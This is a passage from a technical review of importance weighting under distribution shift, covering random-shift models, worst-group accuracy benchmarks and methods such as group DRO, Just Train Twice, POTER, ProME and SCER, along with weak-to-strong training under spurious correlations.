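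Intervals contained the actual result too rarely, both when they assumed no shift and when they adjusted for participants' characteristics. In one of the projects, the organizers had invited laboratories whose participants they expected to respond as in the original study, so even careful site selection does not remove the problem. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which changes in the inputs explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

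Jin and colleagues found that, in most comparisons, the inputs changed more than the label's relationship with them when both changes were measured on a standardized scale. Adjusting for the inputs can still remove little of the difference in outcomes if the inputs predict the outcome poorly. Suppose average age differs between two sites by 0.3 standard deviations, and the part of the outcome that age does not explain differs by 0.2 of its own standard deviations. If age explains 5% of the variance in the outcome, the age difference moves the average outcome by 0.07 standard deviations and the other change moves it by 0.19. Adjusting for age then removes only about a quarter of the difference.

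The size of the shift in the inputs can therefore serve as a rough upper limit on the size of the unobservable shift. Intervals based on this limit contained the actual result as often as intended and were much shorter than intervals that allow for the worst possible change of a given size.

### Many small random changes

To explain why the two changes would be related in size, Jin and colleagues use a model in which many small, unrelated influences make a new population differ from the old one. They divide all combinations of inputs and outcomes into J small cells of equal probability, multiply each cell's probability by a random positive factor W, and rescale so that the total stays 1. For example, one cell might contain older patients with severe symptoms and good outcomes, who happen to be a little more common at the new hospital. Such changes affect both the inputs and the outcome given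 the inputs, but have no preferred direction.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, derive what this model implies for averages. Take any quantity with variance V, and compare its average in n_s people from the source (the old population) with its average in n_t people from the target. The difference has a variance of approximately

(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²) · V, where δ² = (variance of W)/J

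The same δ² applies to every quantity, so one can estimate it from the inputs and use it for the unobserved outcome. With 1,000 people in each sample, sampling alone produces an expected squared difference of 0.002 · V between the averages. If the squared differences between the input averages are typically 0.006 · V, the excess is 0.004 · V, so δ² is 0.004. The source average is then no more informative than 1/0.004 = 250 observations from the target, however many people the source study includes.

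### Combining random changes with weighting

Some differences between populations are systematic, such as when a hospital specializes in older patients. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore combine both kinds of change. The ratio of target density to source density is w(x_D) · W/(average W), where x_D contains only the inputs that shift systematically, here age, and w is an ordinary importance weight for them. They estimate the average outcome in the target by

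(average of w(x_D) · (y − m(x)) over the source) + (average of m(x) over the target inputs)

This looks like the doubly robust estimate, but it weights only for age. It leaves chance differences in the other inputs unweighted, since matching them would increase the variance without removing the random change in the outcome. The prediction m is a mixture of two models:

m(x) = λ · (prediction from all inputs) + (1 − λ) · (prediction from x_D alone)

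λ = (w/n_s + δ²) / (w/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)

With n_s = 1,000, δ² = 0.004 and w = 1, λ is 0.83 if the target sample has 1,000 people and 0.2 if it has 50. In a small target sample, the averages of the other inputs are too noisy to rely on.

Suppose there is no systematic shift, both samples have 1,000 people, and the outcome has a variance of 1, of which the inputs explain 30%. A standard alternative to the hybrid method chooses weights that make the input averages in the two samples match exactly. If those weights have a mean square of 2, the estimate has a variance of 0.0045. The hybrid method reduces this by only 17%, to 0.00375, because 0.0028 of the variance comes from random change in the outcome given the inputs, which neither method can remove.

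The hybrid method also estimates the uncertainty more realistically. In the same example, someone who used the matching weights and assumed pure covariate shift would calculate a variance of 0.0017, and their 95% interval would contain the target average only about 77% of the time.

Jin and Rothenhäusler report that their method had consistently lower mean squared error than the other weighting methods they tested on three real datasets, each with several sites. They also report better coverage where adjusting for covariate shift alone gave intervals that were too narrow.

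Ordinary weighting assumes that the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. The hybrid method allows it to change, but assumes that the change is random, has no preferred direction and is as strong as the random change in the inputs. The estimate is then right on average over the many target populations that could have arisen, but not for the particular one at hand. The theory also assumes that the systematically shifting inputs are known and that their weights have an upper limit, which rules out input values missing from the source.

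As a partial check, any differences that remain between the input averages after weighting should be no larger than sampling and δ² would produce. This check uses only inputs, so it could not detect the reversed test strips. The English proficiency example does not fit the model well either, because the change was concentrated in one group of workers and had an identifiable cause. Jin and colleagues likewise limit their interpretation to studies whose organizers try to keep conditions the same. They say the random model may not apply when, for example, a study on university students is followed by one on middle-aged people.

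## What weighting achieves on benchmarks

Most tests of weighting under group shift use the same four datasets and report worst-group accuracy. In each dataset, the smallest group makes up about 1% or less of the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Nuisance | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | 4,795 | 56 water birds on land |
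| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 269,038 | 1,003 toxic comments mentioning a religion other than Christianity or Islam |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 implications with negation |

CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of a class (toxic or non-toxic) with one of eight identities. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so balancing the two classes removes much of the imbalance between groups. This doesn't work in Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 1,113 water birds in the training set are on land, because giving all water birds more weight leaves that proportion unchanged.

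### Elaborate methods and simple balancing

Early comparisons were discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods for generalizing to new environments on seven datasets, with the same tuning rules for every method. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialized methods. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected datasets with shifts from real applications, such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras. Models did much worse on the shifted data than on data like the training set, and existing remedies did not close the gap.

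Later studies found larger gains where the groups are known and all of them occur in training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) compared elaborate methods with plain balancing, which either discards examples from the larger groups or samples the smaller groups more often. Balancing was competitive with the best methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods improved on ERM when the problem was a spurious correlation or unequal class sizes, but helped little when the test data contained groups missing from training, as one would expect from the overlap condition.

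Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add their own method, SCER, to results from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. They search each method's settings at random, keep those with the highest worst-group accuracy and repeat the run with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Park, Kim and colleagues produced the SCER figures and took the other rows from Yang and colleagues. LISA trains on blends of two examples that share either the label or the nuisance.

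| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| Balanced resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 74.0 | 76.8 |

Resampling raises worst-group accuracy by 25 points on CelebA and by 5 to 10 points on the other datasets. On CelebA and CivilComments, it achieves most of the improvement that the best method in the table does. Group DRO is clearly better than resampling on MultiNLI, as it was in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, but worse on CivilComments.

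Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds in this table, but other papers report 90.6% or 91.4%. Balancing scores 77.7% in the table, while Idrissi and colleagues report 87.6%. Tuning can therefore change a result by ten points or more, which is larger than most of the differences between the methods. A new method that reports 91% next to a baseline of 78.6% may owe much of its lead to a poorly tuned baseline.

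Balancing can also fail if training goes on too long. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that balancing the classes while fine-tuning pretrained models could make worst-group accuracy fall as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. This could happen whether they sampled the rarer class more often or weighted its loss. The finding fits the theory of interpolating models, in which weights lose their effect once the model has fitted every example.

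Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on some datasets, depending on how the groups were distributed between the classes. In Waterbirds, for example, cutting the 3,682 land birds to 1,113, the number of water birds, would also cut the rare land birds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues proposed combining discarding with resampling, which could outperform either one alone.

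### How much depends on group labels in the validation set

Many methods train without group labels, but most of them still use group labels in the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for these choices than for training itself. This is because using the background raises a model's average accuracy on data like the training set, so choosing by it can undo what the weights achieved.

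*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts published results by the labels each method uses. The table shows some of these results as worst-group accuracy in percent. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data. XRM infers the groups without group labels, then passes the inferred groups to group DRO.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
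|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with group DRO | No | No | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Just Train Twice | No | For choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| DFR | No | For fitting and choosing | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Balanced group sampling | Yes | For choosing settings | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | For choosing settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

These figures come from separate papers with different protocols, so small differences mean little. Still, XRM is within about three points of group DRO on Waterbirds and ahead of it on the other two datasets, without using any group labels. On these benchmarks, then, methods can recover the groups well enough from the data. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Puli, Joshi and colleagues, because on all of these benchmarks networks learn the spurious relationship early and get the exceptions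 wrong, which methods can exploit.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested their method, POTER, on Waterbirds with and without group labels in the validation set, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. POTER scored 90.9% with the labels. Without the labels, they chose the settings by average accuracy, and it scored 89.3%.

This small loss probably depends on the composition of the Waterbirds validation set, which contains 467 land birds on land and 466 on water, and 133 water birds on each background. Because each class is split almost evenly between the backgrounds, the background does not help predict the class, and a model that relies on it gets a low average accuracy. The validation set therefore provides information about the target distribution even without group labels. A validation set with the same correlation as the training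 set would not provide this information. Jo and colleagues also attribute the result to the balanced validation data.

Validation data can also be better than training data for fitting a model. Wang and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a trained network on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with data from the training set and 92.5% with data from the validation set. On CelebA, the two figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. They attribute the difference to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. Another likely cause is that the network has already fitted the training images, so its features for them are cleaner than its features for new images.

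The validation groups are small as well. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of measured accuracy is 2.6 percentage points for a group of 133 images and about 2.2 points for the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set. If two settings differ by a point, the choice between them is therefore largely a matter of chance.

### Inferring the weights from a model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) popularized training a second model with extra weight on the examples a first model got wrong. Across four tasks, this method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

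The method depends heavily on how long the first model trains and how many times its mistakes are repeated. If the first stage is too short, the mistakes are nearly random, and if it is too long, the network memorizes the exceptions and makes no mistakes. Park and colleagues search first stages of between 20% and 80% of the training time, and repetition factors from 1 to about 316. Training data without group labels does not show which combination is right, so the method needs group labels in the validation set.

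Wrong labels cause a more serious problem, because a model also tends to get mislabelled examples wrong. The Waterbirds training set has 240 birds on an unusual background. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would mislabel about 480 birds, and the second model would give extra weight to both kinds of example.

Knowing the groups does not prevent a method from upweighting mislabeled examples if the groups are defined by the wrong labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the group "water birds on land" contains about 50 real water birds and 350 mislabeled land birds. Any method that gives this group a quarter of the total weight, including plain balancing, puts most of that weight on mislabeled examples.

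### Optimal-transport weights under label noise

POTER derives its weights from distances between images instead of from losses. It needs a reference sample, for which Jo and colleagues use validation images from the rare groups. Optimal transport matches the training sample to the reference sample so that the average squared distance between the features of matched images is as small as possible. POTER only matches images that have the same label.

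The solution also gives a number f for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for slightly more. The number is high for a land bird on land, because such images are plentiful in training and far from the reference images. It is low for a land bird on water. The weight is then proportional to

exp(−f/τ)

where τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 1, an image whose f is lower by 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight. Finally, POTER gives both classes the same total weight, limits the largest weights and trains a single model.

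The resulting weights are close to those of plain balancing, although POTER does not use group labels for the training data. The table compares the average weight in each Waterbirds group with the weight that would make all four groups count equally.

| Group | Training images | POTER, average weight | Exact balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
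| Water birds on land | 56 | 10.19 | 21.41 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 1.87 | 1.13 |

POTER gives the land birds almost exactly the weight that balancing would, but the water birds on land get about half of what balancing would give them. POTER also varies the weights within each group, so a water bird in front of both land and water gets more weight than one on open water.

The weights need to account for competition among training images for the same reference images. When Jo and colleagues replaced f with an image's distance to its nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Distance alone can give a high weight to any number of training images near the same reference image, whereas optimal transport makes them share that reference image's limited mass.

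The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when a share of the training labels is flipped at random. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then retrains the last layer. END selects examples by the model's uncertainty. The results for END and Just Train Twice come from the paper that introduced END, and Jo and colleagues ran the other methods.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% |
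|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

Methods that rely on the loss perform very poorly, as the counts above suggest. POTER performs best on Waterbirds and matches END on CelebA with 30% noise. Its lead over KNN-RAD was even larger when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the rare groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER scored 78.3% on Waterbirds and KNN-RAD scored 7.5%. KNN-RAD scored so low because most of the neighbours it uses then have wrong labels.

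On CivilComments, POTER had no advantage under heavy noise. At 30% noise, it scored 63.1%, and a method that reweights the last layer by loss scored 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the dataset, where balancing the classes accounts for most of the improvement.

The protection also relies on correctly labelled reference images. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.5% when the training labels were clean but 30% of the reference labels were flipped. The number of reference images matters less, since accuracy was still 89.8% with about 60 of them instead of 599.

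The comparison omits plain balancing, so it does not show how much the transport weights add to balanced sampling with the same training settings. Those settings may matter because, on Waterbirds, POTER uses an L2 penalty of 1.0, the strength that made group DRO effective in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, and chooses when to stop training by worst-group accuracy.

### Environments built from prototypes

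ProME splits the training data into two environments and then applies the penalties of IRM and V-REx. To make the split, it computes a prototype for each class, the average feature vector of that class's images. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. A water bird on land resembles the average land bird, so its margin is low. ProME puts the half of the images with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other.

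After training, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the best one. Wang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. In their table, balanced group sampling reaches 87.6%, 84.3% and 72.0%, but those figures come from another paper, and balanced group sampling does not fit anything on the validation data.

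Their own controls on Waterbirds suggest that the environments contribute little to the final result:

| Variant | Before refitting the last layer (%) | After refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Environments from margins | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Environments from losses | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Environments from a separate, fixed network | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Environments from margins, no invariance penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

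Before the last layer is retrained on balanced data, the variants differ by up to 12 points. Afterwards they are within 1.3 points of each other, and the variant without any penalty is slightly ahead of the standard one. In a shorter test on CivilComments, the spread similarly shrank from 10 points to 0.3. Nearly all of the lasting gain therefore comes from the retraining. The 6.5-point lead on CivilComments over the best earlier figure in their table probably comes from something other than the environments, such as a difference in protocol.

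Wang and colleagues also report that birds on an unusual background make up 68% of the low-margin environment. That figure cannot come from the full Waterbirds training set. Only 240 of its 4,795 images have an unusual background, so they can make up at most about 10% of any half of the set. The figure seems to describe a more balanced subset.

### Penalizing the direction of the nuisance

SCER keeps the group DRO weights and adds a penalty on the network's features. It averages the features of each group and uses the averages to calculate a background direction (how the average changes with the background when the class is the same) and a class direction (how it changes with the class when the background is the same). The penalty rises when the last layer uses the background direction and falls when it uses the class direction.

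Park and colleagues derive this from a formula for a linear classifier on normally distributed features, in the extreme case where each class occurs on only one background in training:

worst-group error = Φ(S/2 − C/2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S is how far the classifier's output moves when only the background changes, and C is how far it moves when only the class changes. Both are measured in standard deviations of the output. With C = 3, the error is 16% when S = 1 and 7% when S = 0.

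The table gives worst-group accuracies, in percent, from an experiment by Park and colleagues that tests weighting and the penalty on Colored-MNIST as the minority shrinks. A quarter of the labels are random errors, so the best possible accuracy is about 75%. The columns differ in how often colour and label agree in training, and in the last one a whole group is missing.

| Method | 80% agreement | 95% | 99% | One group missing |
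|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group (images) | 3,002 | 731 | 138 | 0 |
| ERM | 30.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Balanced resampling | 72.2 | 70.7 | 45.4 | 16.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 70.7 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| SCER | 73.6 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 59.6 |

Plain resampling is within about two points of the best method as long as the smallest group has several hundred images. At 95%, group DRO's weights gain 60 points over ERM, and the penalty adds two more. When the smallest group has 138 images, balancing fails and the penalty helps noticeably.

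The last column shows a case that weights cannot fix, but SCER still reaches 59.6%. One class occurs in both colours, so its images show how colour changes the features, and the penalty can use this information for the other class. This works only if colour affects both classes in a similar way.

### Have pretrained models changed the ranking?

The networks in the four main benchmarks were pretrained, usually on ImageNet photographs or general text, so these results describe fine-tuning. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally have better worst-group accuracy, but only when combined with suitable class balancing. Balancing is therefore still necessary, but pretraining has narrowed the differences among the more elaborate methods, because a good pretrained network often contains the stable features and a balanced last layer can use them.

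Features from a newer image model do not always improve worst-group accuracy. When Jo and colleagues computed their weights with features from the more recent SigLIP 2, without retuning the method, average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 92.7% to 95.2%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.9%.

Pretrained models also raise a new question about balance, because they increasingly learn from labels that another model produced. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model, the teacher, labels data for a stronger one, the student. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when the minority's share is *a* in the teacher's labelled data and *b* in the data the teacher labels for the student.

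They answer with a linear regression model. If student and teacher represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their errors on test data with equal groups are proportional to

teacher: k + (0.5 − a)² · M

student: 1 + (b − a)² · M

where k is one plus the number of features in which the teacher represents the group, and M measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. Take k = 2, M = 50 and a teacher trained with a 10% minority. Its error is 2 + 8 = 10. A student whose data also have a 10% minority has an error of 1. If someone balances the student's data, its error rises to 1 + 8 = 9, and nearly all of the improvement is gone.

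This happens because a regression is most accurate near the average of its training data. The student learns the teacher's rule at the average of the student's data. If that average moves away from the average of the teacher's data, the student learns the rule where the teacher is less reliable. Balancing helps when the labels are correct, but it can hurt when they come from a biased model.

Experiments with five pretrained image models on four datasets agreed with the theory. When the teacher's data were imbalanced, the student's advantage over the teacher was largest if the student's data were also imbalanced, and it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. When the teacher's data were balanced, more minority examples helped the student. These experiments trained only the last layer of each image model, so the results do not apply directly to training language models.

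As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. This loss also weights the examples, because its gradient is that of log loss multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.04. Just Train Twice, by contrast, raises the weight of such examples. Liu and colleagues' method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets.

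Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply importance weighting to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses where someone has marked the better one. They weight each pair's loss to match the conditions in which people will use the model, and report that this helped under several kinds of shift. This kind of fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, so the weights should still have an effect, as they did early in training in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.
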